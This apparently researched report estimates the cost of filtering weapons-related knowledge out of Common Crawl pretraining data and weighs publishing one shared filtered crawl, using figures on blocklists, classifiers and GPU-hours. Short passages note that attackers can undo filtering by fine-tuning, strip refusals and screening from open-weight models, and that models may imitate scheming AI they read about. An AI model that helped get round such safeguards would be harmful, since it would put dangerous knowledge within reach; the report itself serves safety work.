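# The cost of filtering dangerous content from web-scale training data, and the case for sharing one filtered crawl

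## Web crawls, training corpora and safety filters

Developers first train a large language model on a pretraining corpus, a body of text that can run to trillions of words, and then tune it to follow instructions. Most of this text comes from the web, much of it through Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has collected web pages since 2008 and offers its archive for free. Some of those pages contain information that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Developers who do not want a model to learn this information can use a safety filter, which finds and removes such text before training.

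Filtering takes money and effort, and it can remove useful text along with the dangerous. Someone on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, asked whether a safe version of Common Crawl exists, with the dangerous parts removed or at least labelled so that others could easily remove them. Such a version could save developers some of the effort. One issue is how much computing, storage and engineering filtering requires of a developer, and how much useful knowledge is lost. A separate issue is whether one organisation should filter the data once and offer everybody the result, a shared filtered crawl.

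### From web page to training text

Common Crawl publishes a new crawl of more than two billion web pages about once a month. Its crawler, a program that downloads pages automatically, skips those that a site's owner has closed to it through robots.txt, a file of instructions for such programs. It takes more pages from sites with high "harmonic centrality", which are sites that many links lead to, directly or through a few other sites. The result is a sample of the web, and Common Crawl's main engineer called the portion it captures "very, very small" in a 2023 interview for *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024).

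Successive crawls also overlap. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 0.7 billion of the 2.14 billion pages in one recent crawl came from addresses that no earlier crawl had visited.

Common Crawl fights spam but otherwise leaves harmful pages in. Its director told Baack that a researcher measuring hate speech needs the hateful pages, and that anyone who wants to change a language model should remove text "at the point of use". So the cleaning falls to developers. (The largest of them depend on Common Crawl less: Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have crawlers of their own.)

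Developers must first extract the text from each web page. Common Crawl publishes the raw pages, including their code, in WARC format and a plain-text version in WET format. Many developers don't use the WET files. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish model, reports extracting text from the raw files instead because the WET files still contain menus and other boilerplate. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes the same choice. WET files with the dangerous content removed would therefore be of little use to either project.

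*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives unusually full counts for the later steps. The developers began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls, running to the end of 2024. They first used simple rules to remove documents that came from a list of spam and adult sites, were too short or too long, were full of symbols or repetition, or were not identified as English by a language classifier. This left 38.8 billion documents. Removing exact copies cut the number to 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies cut it to 9.8 billion. A final pass cut long repeated passages out of the surviving documents, removing 14% of the remaining text and leaving 9.7 billion documents.

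The developers then sorted these documents into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 quality bands. To decide how much to take from each topic, they trained many tiny models on different mixtures and compared the results. Each model had 30 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Small comparative training runs like these are called ablation runs, and a developer who adds a safety filter may need more of them.

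The finished corpus holds 5.93 trillion tokens, the units of text that a language model reads, which are on average a little shorter than an English word. Common Crawl supplied 76.1% of the tokens and academic PDFs that the developers crawled themselves supplied 13.6%. Most of the rest was computer code. Using a filtered Common Crawl would still have left the PDFs unfiltered, and academic papers are a likely place to find advanced virology.

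*CuraWeb* (2026), by contrast, removed exact copies before applying most of its other rules. This reduced the crawl from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and filtering out banned web addresses then left 39.1 billion.

### How big Common Crawl is

In July 2026 Common Crawl archived 2.14 billion pages, or 364 tebibytes (TiB) of uncompressed content. A tebibyte is about 1.1 trillion bytes. The October crawl was slightly larger, at 371 TiB. The whole archive exceeds 10 pebibytes (10,240 TiB). That figure probably counts compressed files, since the archive contains more than a hundred crawls and a month's files now take up about 108 TiB compressed.

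People easily confuse the sizes of Common Crawl's full archive, a single monthly crawl and the training text extracted from it. The LessWrong question gave the size of Common Crawl as 400 terabytes, which is roughly one month's crawl before compression. Very little of a raw crawl ends up as training text, which adds to the confusion.

| What one is measuring | Documents | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
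| One raw crawl, August 2026, uncompressed | 2.14 billion | 360 TiB | Paris and colleagues |
| The same crawl as compressed WARC files | 2.14 billion | 84.78 TiB | Paris and colleagues |
| Its plain text as compressed WET files | not listed | 5.84 TiB | Paris and colleagues |
| 104 crawls before cleaning | 252.6 billion | not listed | *Olmo 3* |
| The same 104 crawls, English only, without duplicates | 9.7 billion | 33 TiB uncompressed, about 8 trillion tokens | *Olmo 3* |
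| The part of them in the finished corpus | 3.15 billion | 4.51 trillion tokens | *Olmo 3* |

The cleaned English text of 104 crawls takes up less than a tenth of the space of one uncompressed monthly crawl. A safety filter's workload depends on the number of documents. For Olmo 3, a filter run straight after text extraction would have had to examine 252.6 billion documents, while one run after duplicates were removed would have had to examine 9.7 billion, 26 times fewer. A price for "filtering Common Crawl" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies which of these collections is being filtered.

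### What a safety filter removes

A quality filter removes text that its developers judge useless for training. *Olmo 3* uses a classifier, a model that scores each document, trained to give higher scores to text that resembles good answers to questions and helpful chat. Such training does not teach a classifier to give a low score to a clear, accurate explanation of how to make a virus more infectious, and the classifier may well score it highly.

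Toxicity filters target abuse, hatred and often sexual content. When Google built C4, a widely reused corpus from 2019, it dropped every page containing a word from a public list of obscenities. Baack notes that the list mainly targets pornography but also removed innocuous pages from LGBTQIA+ communities. A weapons manual containing none of the listed words would pass this filter.

The safety filters at issue in the cost debate target dangerous knowledge rather than toxicity. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, suspect that this difference determines whether filtering works. Toxicity is a tendency that a model can display without precise information, whereas scientific and engineering facts are precise and a model learns them from a small share of its training documents, so removing those documents may keep the facts out. They offer this hypothesis to explain why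 filtering for toxicity has had mixed results elsewhere. Dataset descriptions often blur the distinction. Qiu, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *WanJuan-CC*, present a "safe" dataset made from Common Crawl, and the classifier in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* scores safety alongside grammar and information density. A developer cannot tell from the word "safe" alone whether anyone looked for weapons knowledge. IBM's GneissWeb annotations, which Common Crawl now distributes, don't show this either, because they label pages by quality and topic.

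O'Brien and colleagues built a two-stage filter that runs a quick test on every document, then a test that takes more compute on the documents flagged by the first. The first stage used a blocklist of suspicious terms, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons. It flagged any document with two or more of the terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents were not flagged and stayed in the corpus without further review. In the second stage, a classifier estimated how likely each flagged document was to contain unwanted knowledge, and the filter removed those above a set threshold. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and deleted everything the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of pretraining documents.

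Chen, Tucker and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used another design in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), running a single small classifier over the entire corpus. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing individual tokens instead of whole documents.

Projects define dangerous content differently, though nearly all include biology. Chen and colleagues filtered for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI said it had filtered the training data for its 2025 open-weight model for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (Fortune, 2025). *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) adds cyberattacks. Much of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning it serves legitimate work as well as harm. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the example of virology,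 which helps researchers create vaccines but could also help someone design a deadly pathogen. Researchers also tend to use proxies for dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues measured it with expert-written exam questions that are closely related to weapons work but harmless in themselves, so their filter removed a good deal of ordinary biology.

A few people want to remove text about AI misbehaviour too, because they think a model may imitate the scheming machines it reads about. The LessWrong question put this material first. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Alignment Pretraining* with a blocklist that flagged 9.30% of their pretraining data, including general discussion of AI as well as stories of evil computers. Organisations sharing a filtered crawl would need some agreement on whether to include such text, and a cybersecurity firm or a vaccine laboratory might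 disagree with a maker of general chatbots.

Removing text before training is appealing because knowledge a model never learned is harder to extract from it. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and they screen inputs and outputs. But as Anthropic points out, these measures leave the knowledge in the model, where a determined attacker may still reach it. The problem is worse with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify, because users can switch off the screening and train away the refusals. Unlearning tries to erase knowledge from a finished model, but further training tends to undo this quickly.

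Someone attacking a filtered model has to find the missing material and train the model on it. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) call filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far. However, they estimate that an attacker who already had suitable text could undo the filtering in O'Brien and colleagues' model for under $100.

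### Counting mistakes and computation

An invented example shows how to read the figures researchers give for filters. Of one million web pages, 1,000 are dangerous. A classifier flags for deletion 950 of the dangerous pages and, by mistake, 1% of the harmless ones, which is 9,990 pages. Its recall, the share of dangerous pages that it flags, is 95%. Its precision, the share of flagged pages that are dangerous, is 950 out of 10,940, or 8.7%, so more than nine in ten of the flagged pages are harmless.

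On a test set of 1,000 dangerous and 1,000 harmless pages, the same classifier would flag 950 of the dangerous pages and 10 of the harmless ones, so its precision would be 99%. Precision is higher only because dangerous pages are much more common in the test set than on the web. Researchers often combine precision and recall into the F1 score (their harmonic mean), which here would be 0.97 on the test set and 0.16 on the million pages. A developer can raise the threshold so that the classifier flags fewer harmless pages, but it will then miss more dangerous ones.

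Test documents can also be misleading. The best classifier that Chen and colleagues tried had an F1 score of 0.96 on test documents written by a language model. Yet when they combined it with one that needed less compute and trained a model on the filtered text, that model's score on weapons-related questions rose slightly. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

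The same million pages will do for computation. Suppose that each page is 1,000 tokens long, which makes a billion tokens in all, and that the classifier has 400 million parameters. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and running a model over text takes roughly two FLOPs per parameter per token. The job therefore needs

2 × 400 million × 1 billion = 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs.

Cloud companies bill by the GPU-hour, which is one graphics processor used for one hour. Maiwald and colleagues assume that an H100, a processor made by Nvidia, runs at 34% of its theoretical speed and rents for $4 an hour, which works out to about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs per GPU-hour. At that rate, the classifier would process the million pages in 40 minutes for about $2.70.

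Filtering can use a small share of the FLOPs but account for a much larger share of the bill, because a rented processor costs the same while it waits for data as while it calculates. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their classifier used 0.83% of the FLOPs that went into training the model. Their whole filtering run, however, occupied 80 H100s for about a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours. Tice and colleagues, who trained models of the same size on about as many tokens, put one training run at roughly 20,000 GPU-hours. On that comparison, filtering took about 14% as much processor time as training.

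## The computing cost of scoring a web crawl

The filter that O'Brien and colleagues built appears to need far less compute when measured in FLOPs than in GPU-hours, so a developer planning a similar filter could arrive at very different compute budgets depending on the measure. FLOPs are easier to estimate in advance because they depend mainly on the classifier's size and the amount of text.

### Estimating the computation

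A neural network consists mostly of large tables of parameters. To process one token, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number from the previous layer and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter, so a classifier with n parameters reading T tokens needs about

2nT FLOPs.

Training a model takes more computation than running it, because it also involves calculating how to adjust each parameter. This adds about four operations per parameter per token to the two needed to run the model, so training a model with N parameters on T tokens takes about 6NT FLOPs.

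The formula leaves out the arithmetic that most language models do to compare each token with others in the same document, which grows with the document's length. It also overcounts, because it includes the parameters in the table where the computer looks up each token, and these need almost no arithmetic. Finally, the formula covers only reading. If the classifier writes out an answer, the job can take far longer than you would expect from the FLOP count, because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one after another.

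A classifier with 110 million parameters, which is small by current standards, would need 2 × 110 million × 15 trillion = 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOPs to process 15 trillion tokens. Maiwald and colleagues assume that an H100 performs 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs per GPU-hour, so the job would take 2,750 GPU-hours.

### Word lists, small classifiers and large models

Looking for words on a blocklist is the way to search a crawl that takes the least computation. It needs no neural network or GPU, and a well-written program can look for thousands of terms in a single pass through the text. O'Brien and colleagues left this work out of their FLOP count because it is so small next to the work done on GPUs. But a blocklist can't distinguish a laboratory protocol from a news story that mentions the same virus.

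fastText, a classifier that Facebook researchers released in 2016, is a little more sophisticated. It stores a list of numbers for each word and short phrase, averages the lists for everything in the document, and computes a score from the average. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra-FineWeb*, used lists of 256 numbers and phrases of up to three words. This works out to fewer than a thousand additions per token, compared with 220 million FLOPs for the classifier in the example above. (The 2nT formula doesn't apply to fastText, since nearly all its parameters sit in a lookup table and the program uses only a few of them for each token.) Wang and colleagues report that fastText can score 15 trillion tokens in 1,000 hours on a single machine with 80 CPUs and no GPU.

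fastText can be a blunt tool, though. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), which describes a dataset from the company Essential AI, includes a test on about 104 million documents from Common Crawl. The researchers trained a simple fastText classifier to find mathematics. At a threshold loose enough to catch 98.5% of a set of known mathematics pages, it flagged 47.9% of all the documents. At a stricter threshold it flagged only 3.8% but caught 74.6% of the known pages. Labels from a language model with 32 billion parameters caught 98.0% while flagging just 0.5%. The researchers call their fastText classifier a simple baseline and did not use the known techniques for improving it, so a better one would probably narrow the gap. Still, a developer who deleted everything that such a classifier flagged would lose half the crawl. As the first stage of a two-stage filter, it would only halve the work of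 the second.

Small encoders, neural networks that turn a passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, come next in the compute they need. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used one to build FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They used Llama 3, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to rate 460,000 pages for educational quality from 0 to 5. They then trained a simple scoring layer on top of an encoder with about 110 million parameters to reproduce these ratings. Scoring the 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, their cleaned version of 96 crawls, took 6,000 H100-hours, or 400 per trillion tokens.

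This was a quality filter, but a safety classifier of the same size would take about as long because it would do the same amount of arithmetic. The run took a little more than twice the 2,750 GPU-hours estimated above. It used about 15% of the H100's theoretical speed, whereas Maiwald and colleagues assume 34%.

Essential AI instead used a small language model, with 0.5 billion parameters, to label 23.6 billion documents, or 24 trillion tokens, in 12 categories such as subject, type of page and technical correctness. This took about 90,000 GPU-hours on AMD's MI300X, a competitor to the H100. That is 3,750 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, more than nine times the figure for FineWeb-Edu.

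The classifier's size explains only part of this difference. The formula gives 2.4 × 10²² FLOPs, which would take 20,000 GPU-hours at the speed Maiwald and colleagues assumed for the H100, and the MI300X has a higher rated speed than the H100. But Essential AI's classifier generated its labels as text, using an average of 51 tokens per document.

*Essential-Web v1.0* reports how much each change to its classifier sped up labelling. The 32-billion-parameter model, given full instructions and allowed to write a full answer, labelled 1.4 documents per second on each GPU. Switching to the 0.5-billion-parameter model, which is 64 times smaller, made the job only 3.6 times faster. Cutting the answer from 791 tokens to 51 then made it ten times faster, and removing the instructions gave a further factor of 1.4, for a final speed of 70 documents per second. Replacing the written labels with a layer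 that outputs scores directly would have raised the speed to 189 documents per second, and the whole job would then have taken about 35,000 GPU-hours. A safety filter usually needs only one score per document, so its developers have little reason to use a classifier that generates text.

In the same measurements, DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, processed 0.54 documents per second on each GPU. At that speed, scoring all 23.6 billion documents would have taken 12 million GPU-hours. These speeds date from 2025 and depend heavily on software. With an older version of the same software, DeepSeek-V3 processed only 0.14 documents per second. But even if the large model ran ten times faster, it would still need more than ten times as many GPU-hours as the small one.

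Both projects avoided this computation by using a large model to label a sample and then training a small model to imitate it. Labelling the sample can still take a lot of computing. Essential AI labelled 104.6 million documents with the 32-billion-parameter model, which at the measured speed would have taken at least 20,000 GPU-hours on top of the 90,000. It then trained the small model on 82 billion tokens of this text, but found that 12 billion gave similar accuracy, so a developer repeating the exercise could skip most of the labelling.

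### What this costs in dollars

H100 rental prices vary widely between providers, and they rose during 2026. The price was just under $2 an hour in January and close to $3 by August, according to figures from the data company Silicon Data cited in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian news report. Other data, reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, show a 35% rise since the start of the year. On-demand prices are higher. The cloud company Nebius announced that its price would rise from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour on October 1, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists prepaid blocks of time from Amazon at $5.97 an hour.

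At Nebius's $4.50, scoring FineWeb would cost $27,000. At $3 it would cost $18,000, and at Amazon's price about $36,000.

The MI300X is harder to price. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median of $5.45 an hour in November 2026 for a group of recent chips that includes it. The group also includes Nvidia's much more powerful B200 and a consumer graphics card, so the median is only a rough guide. At that price, Essential AI's labelling run would cost about $490,000.

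Nebius's new prices for ordinary processors are $0.015 an hour for each virtual CPU and $0.0045 an hour for each gibibyte of memory. If each of the 80 CPUs corresponds to one virtual CPU with four gibibytes of memory, scoring 15 trillion tokens with fastText would cost about $2,600.

| Method | Source of the timing | Processor time per trillion tokens | Cost per trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
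| fastText | Wang and colleagues | 5,300 CPU-hours | $180 |
| Encoder, about 110 million parameters | Penedo and colleagues | 400 H100-hours | $1,800 |
| Language model, 0.5 billion parameters, short labels | *Essential-Web v1.0* | 3,750 MI300X-hours | $20,000 |
| Language model, 32 billion parameters, full answers | Calculated from speeds in *Essential-Web v1.0* | 195,000 MI300X-hours | $1.1 million |
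| DeepSeek-V3, full answers | Calculated from speeds in *Essential-Web v1.0* | 506,000 MI300X-hours | $2.8 million |

fastText does several hundred thousand times less arithmetic per token than the encoder, yet it is only about ten times cheaper. With a method this light, the computer probably spends much of its time loading the text and splitting it into words, so a still simpler classifier would save little.

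A developer could also pay a company to run a commercial model. Such companies generally charge by the million tokens. At 10 cents per million, reading 15 trillion tokens would cost $1.5 million, more than 50 times the cost of scoring FineWeb with the encoder. The developer would also pay for the model's answers and for the instructions sent with every document. Web pages average about 1,000 tokens, so 500 tokens of instructions per page would raise the reading cost by half.

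### The two-stage filter step by step

If the first stage of a two-stage filter costs a per token, the second costs b, and a fraction f of the tokens reaches the second stage, the average cost per token is a + fb. This total is low when a and f are both small. But the second stage cannot recover a dangerous document that the first one misses. If the first stage catches 98% of dangerous documents and the second catches 95% of those, the filter as a whole catches 93%.

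O'Brien and colleagues started with scientific papers that specialists had sorted into two groups, one containing knowledge related to biological weapons and the other on general biology. They gave 15,231 of the weapons-related papers to Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and asked it to pick out scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. They then asked it whether each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. Finally, they dropped terms that appeared mostly in the general biology papers, which left a blocklist of 6,178 terms.

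Many of the blocklist's terms are common in biology, such as "bioinformatics", "coronaviruses" and "memory b cells". On a test set of papers and web pages, the blocklist caught 98% of the unwanted documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were unwanted. This is a reasonable trade-off for a first stage, since the second stage can clear the harmless documents.

The main training corpus contained about 410 million documents and 500 billion tokens. The blocklist flagged 8.42% of the documents, or about 34.5 million. The researchers also filtered 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text for a short final phase of training called annealing. Half of this text came from the web, and much of the rest from academic papers, Wikipedia and collections of questions and answers. The blocklist flagged 9.36% of the annealing documents.

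For the second stage, the researchers trained ModernBERT-Large, an encoder with 395 million parameters, to recognise the unwanted documents. It can process at most 8,192 tokens at a time, so they split longer documents into chunks and removed a document if any chunk scored above the threshold.

To train this encoder, they needed examples that looked more like the web than scientific papers do. They had a language model rewrite papers as news-style articles, lectures and exams, and they had Llama 3.3 label about 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had flagged. The final training set had 198,184 documents, and about a third were weapons-related.

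The threshold strongly affects how much text the filter removes but not the computing cost, because the encoder must score every flagged document anyway. In the standard version, the researchers set the threshold very low, at 0.0105, to avoid missing dangerous text. When they raised it to 0.5, the filter removed only 0.94% of the main corpus, so only about one in nine of the documents flagged by the blocklist scored above 0.5. A more selective blocklist could save much of the second stage's work, and O'Brien and colleagues expect that improving the blocklist would reduce the cost.

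They estimate the computation for each part of the job as follows. The percentages come from dividing each figure by the total.

| Job | FLOPs | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling with Llama 3.3 | 4.45 × 10¹⁹ | 17% |
| Generating synthetic documents | 1.33 × 10²⁰ | 51% |
| Training the encoder | 6.08 × 10¹⁸ | 2% |
| Filtering the main corpus | 6.92 × 10¹⁹ | 26% |
| Filtering the annealing text | 7.77 × 10¹⁸ | 3% |
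| Total | 2.62 × 10²⁰ | |

More than two thirds of the computation went into making examples for the classifier. This part is fixed, because a developer with 30 times as much text would not need 30 times as many examples. The figure for synthetic documents may be too high. The researchers attribute that work to the 70-billion-parameter model in their FLOP estimate, but elsewhere they describe using an 8-billion-parameter model to rewrite the papers.

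The filtering figures also suggest that the flagged documents were unusually long. Dividing the 6.92 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs by two FLOPs for each of the encoder's 395 million parameters gives about 88 billion tokens. That is 17.5% of the main corpus's tokens, but the blocklist flagged only 8.42% of its documents. For the annealing text, the same calculation gives about 20% of the tokens, compared with 9.36% of the documents. This makes sense because a long document has more chances to contain two terms from the list. A developer who estimates f by counting documents may therefore underestimate the second stage's work by half.

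Training the model took 3.14 × 10²² FLOPs, and dividing the total for filtering by this number gives the 0.83%. O'Brien and colleagues measured training compute at about 8.32NT, higher than the usual estimate of 6NT mainly because their software saved memory by repeating some calculations. With the usual factor of 6, the share would be 1.16%. They also tried a filter that used less compute, deleting everything the blocklist flagged in the main corpus and running the encoder only on the annealing text. This lowered the share only modestly, to 0.61%, because making examples still took the same compute.

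### Why the filter took 18% as many GPU-hours

The 14% estimate compares the filtering run's 2,880 GPU-hours with a training run by Tice and colleagues. O'Brien and colleagues estimate 15,632 GPU-hours for training their own model, and the filtering run equals about 18% of that. They do not make this comparison, but it follows from their figures.

At $4.50 an hour, the filtering run would cost about $13,000 and training would cost about $70,000.

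The gap between 0.83% and 18% understates the difference, because the 2,880 GPU-hours probably cover only filtering and not making examples. Filtering accounts for 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, or 0.25% of the training total. Spread over 2,880 GPU-hours, this is about 7.4 trillion FLOPs per second on each processor, less than 1% of the H100's theoretical maximum of 989 trillion. Training ran 75 times faster, at 558 trillion, or 56% of the maximum, which is why filtering took 18% as much time as training with only 0.25% of the arithmetic.

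Several things could have slowed the filter down. The blocklist stage runs on ordinary CPUs, so if the researchers ran it on the GPU machines, the GPUs would have sat idle until it finished. That could have taken a while if the program searched for each of the 6,178 terms separately. Reading half a trillion tokens from storage and writing the results also takes time. In the second stage, documents processed together often differ in length, and many programs pad the shorter ones with blanks that the processor still has to work through. The researchers also trained the encoder using 32-bit numbers. If they ran it in 32-bit too, it would have been much slower than in the 16-bit format they used for the main model.

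None of these problems is inherent in filtering. Penedo and colleagues' run achieved about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs per GPU-hour. At that rate, the encoder would have processed both parts of the corpus in 140 GPU-hours, and the full computation of 2.62 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, including the examples, would have taken about 480 GPU-hours. That is 3% of the GPU-hours used for training and would have cost roughly $2,100.

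The two-stage filter took about 5,200 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, 13 times as many as FineWeb-Edu's classifier, even though that classifier processed every document. Part of the difference is that ModernBERT-Large is 3.6 times bigger. But if O'Brien and colleagues had skipped the blocklist and run ModernBERT-Large over all 550 billion tokens as efficiently as FineWeb-Edu ran its classifier, they would have needed only about 800 GPU-hours. A developer who can keep the GPUs busy may therefore find that a one-stage filter takes little enough compute to be practical, and it would avoid the risk of a blocklist missing something.

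The 18% is therefore better evidence of how much computing a research team used on its first attempt than of the minimum that filtering requires. It is still a useful warning for small developers, who may not have engineers to spare for speeding up a job that runs once. But O'Brien and colleagues trained several models on the filtered text, so filtering used less than 18% per model.

### Larger models

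Filtering takes up a smaller share of the budget as the trained model grows. Suppose a developer scores a fraction f of T tokens with a classifier of n parameters, then trains a model of N parameters on T tokens. Scoring takes 2nfT FLOPs and training takes 6NT, so scoring as a share of training is

2nfT / 6NT = nf / (3N).

The share doesn't depend on the amount of text, which cancels out. For a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the parameters used for each token. This table gives the share for a classifier the size of ModernBERT-Large if it scores every token and if it scores only the 17.5% that a blocklist passes on to it.

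| Size of the trained model | Scoring every token | Scoring 17.5% of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 13% | 2.3% |
| 7 billion | 1.9% | 0.33% |
| 100 billion | 0.13% | 0.023% |
| 1 trillion | 0.013% | 0.0023% |

These figures leave out the cost of making examples and assume that scoring and training use the processors equally well. But an inefficient filter also adds a smaller share to the cost of training a larger model. For a 100-billion-parameter model and 15 trillion tokens, filtering as slowly as O'Brien and colleagues did would take about 79,000 GPU-hours and cost $350,000. Training at their speed would take about 6.2 million GPU-hours and cost $28 million, so the filter would add 1.3% to the training cost. A classifier as fast as FineWeb-Edu's would add 0.1%.

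Developers often score more text than the model trains on, although the formula assumes the two amounts are equal. If they score S tokens and train on D, the share becomes nfS / (3ND). Penedo and colleagues scored 15 trillion tokens to select the 1.3 trillion in FineWeb-Edu, so S was more than 11 times D.

The ratio for a safety filter depends on where it comes in the sequence of cleaning steps. For Olmo 3, a filter would have scored about three web documents for every one in the finished corpus if run just before the final selection, and 80 if run straight after text extraction. For a 100-billion-parameter model and a one-stage filter, scoring 80 would raise the share from 0.13% to around 11%, if the documents were of similar length. Running the safety filter late is therefore one of the easiest ways to save money.

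Scoring can also take less compute relative to training. Developers sometimes train on the same text more than once, and they can use one set of scores for several models. In both cases they need to score the text only once.

### Classifiers that score each token

Removing individual tokens requires a score for every token. Neil Rathi and Alec Radford filter this way in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

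The researchers first had to find examples, since hardly any datasets label individual tokens. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They applied it to Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters, and found 600 features related to medicine. If a token strongly activated at least two of these features, they labelled it as medical, and they extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one.

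They considered this procedure too expensive to run over the whole corpus, so they used it to label a sample and trained much smaller classifiers on the result. The training set contained only 8.2 million tokens.

Whether "virus" is a medical word depends on the words both before and after it. The researchers therefore built each classifier from a pair of small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, with a simple scoring layer on top. They compared these with ModernBERT-Large and with a small encoder they trained themselves. The table below gives F1 scores on a test set of educational web pages. Its parameter counts cover both models in a pair, as does Rathi and Radford's figure of 122 million for the smallest pair.

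| Classifier | Parameters | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-Large | 395 million | 0.812 |
| Small encoder trained on educational web pages | 65 million | 0.834 |
| Pair of language models trained on the same kind of pages | 122 million | 0.880 |
| Same pair, with half the training text from medical papers | 122 million | 0.877 |
| Larger pair, same mixture | 226 million | 0.885 |
| Largest pair, same mixture | 448 million | 0.894 |

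The 65-million-parameter encoder beat ModernBERT-Large with about a sixth of the computation. The smallest pair did much better still, with less than a third of ModernBERT-Large's computation. The largest pair needs 3.7 times as much computation as the smallest but improves on it by less than 0.02. These results suggest that O'Brien and colleagues could have used a smaller classifier, but they don't establish it, because Rathi and Radford trained only a scoring layer on top of ModernBERT-Large. O'Brien and colleagues adjusted all its parameters, which often improves accuracy.

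Rathi and Radford write that running their classifiers takes "a small fraction of pretraining compute". The formula gives a rough estimate of that fraction. Scoring every token with the largest pair would take about 8% as many FLOPs as training their largest model, which has 1.8 billion parameters, and the smallest pair would take about 2%. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the largest pair would take 0.15%.

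Building the classifier is also cheap. The two models in the largest pair each trained on about 18 billion tokens. At Maiwald and colleagues' assumed speed, training both would take around 40 GPU-hours, or $180.

A blocklist would save less with this method, at least for a common subject like medicine. Only about 23% of the documents in Rathi and Radford's corpus contained no medical tokens, so even a perfect first stage could skip no more than that. Weapons-related knowledge is much rarer, so a first stage would presumably skip more. Developers could also save money by filtering only the text that the model sees late in training, but when Rathi and Radford began filtering 40% of the way through, it was about ten times less effective than filtering from the start.

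Their judgement that running a 9-billion-parameter model over all the text would take too much compute depends on the size of the model being trained. For their own 1.8-billion-parameter model, scoring the text this way would have taken more compute than training. For a 100-billion-parameter model, it would add about 3% to the training compute, which a large developer might well accept if the bigger classifier made fewer mistakes.

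## Storage, engineering and the cost of choosing a filter

The most convincing way to test whether a bigger classifier makes fewer mistakes is to train models on the text it lets through. This can cost far more than running the filter. Storing and moving the text is a minor expense for most developers, but it could be a large one for anyone who republishes a whole crawl.

### Storing and moving the text

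Amazon stores Common Crawl's archive at its own expense under a programme for public datasets. Developers pay for the computers that process the pages and for storing the output. According to *Amazon S3*, AWS's price page for its storage service, moving data to other Amazon services in the same region is free, so developers who rent Amazon's computers in the same region as the archive pay nothing to transfer it.

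Storing a copy on Amazon S3 costs about $0.023 per gigabyte per month, the standard rate given in Filebase's *AWS S3 Pricing in 2026*. Sending data from Amazon to the internet costs $0.09 per gigabyte at first and $0.07 for larger volumes, according to LeanOps. Moving it between Amazon regions costs $0.01 or $0.02 per gigabyte in AWS's examples. The table applies these prices to a monthly crawl, the full archive and FineWeb, which takes up 44 terabytes according to Hugging Face's report *FineWeb*.

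| Collection | Size | Storage per month | Sending it to the internet once | Moving it to another region at $0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 crawl, raw pages (WARC) | 84.78 TiB | $2,000 | $6,900 | $1,700 |
| Same crawl, plain text (WET) | 5.84 TiB | $140 | $530 | $120 |
| FineWeb, 15 trillion tokens | 44 TB | $1,000 | $3,800 | $880 |
| Common Crawl's full archive | over 10 PiB | $240,000 | by negotiation | $210,000 |

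Storing the full archive would cost $2.9 million a year, although a customer of that size would probably get a discount. An organisation would need a similar budget, or a sponsor like Amazon, to publish a filtered copy of every raw page. Storing only the extracted text, which is what Hugging Face publishes, costs far less.

Downloads could cost the publisher more than storage. At $0.07 per gigabyte, a hundred downloads of FineWeb would cost about $310,000. Amazon has a setting called Requester Pays that bills whoever downloads the data instead of the dataset's owner. The publisher could also use a second host. Common Crawl put its April 2026 crawl in Hugging Face's storage as an experiment, alongside the copy at Amazon. An index of the pages is also available at Hugging Face. davanstrien explains in *Common Crawl × Hugging Face Storage Buckets* that users can search the index by language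 or website and fetch only the pages they want.

Developers also need space for intermediate versions. FineWeb had 36 trillion tokens after its first round of filtering, 20 trillion after duplicates were removed and 15 trillion at the end. If all three versions took up as much space per token as the final one, keeping them would require about 210 terabytes and cost $4,800 a month.

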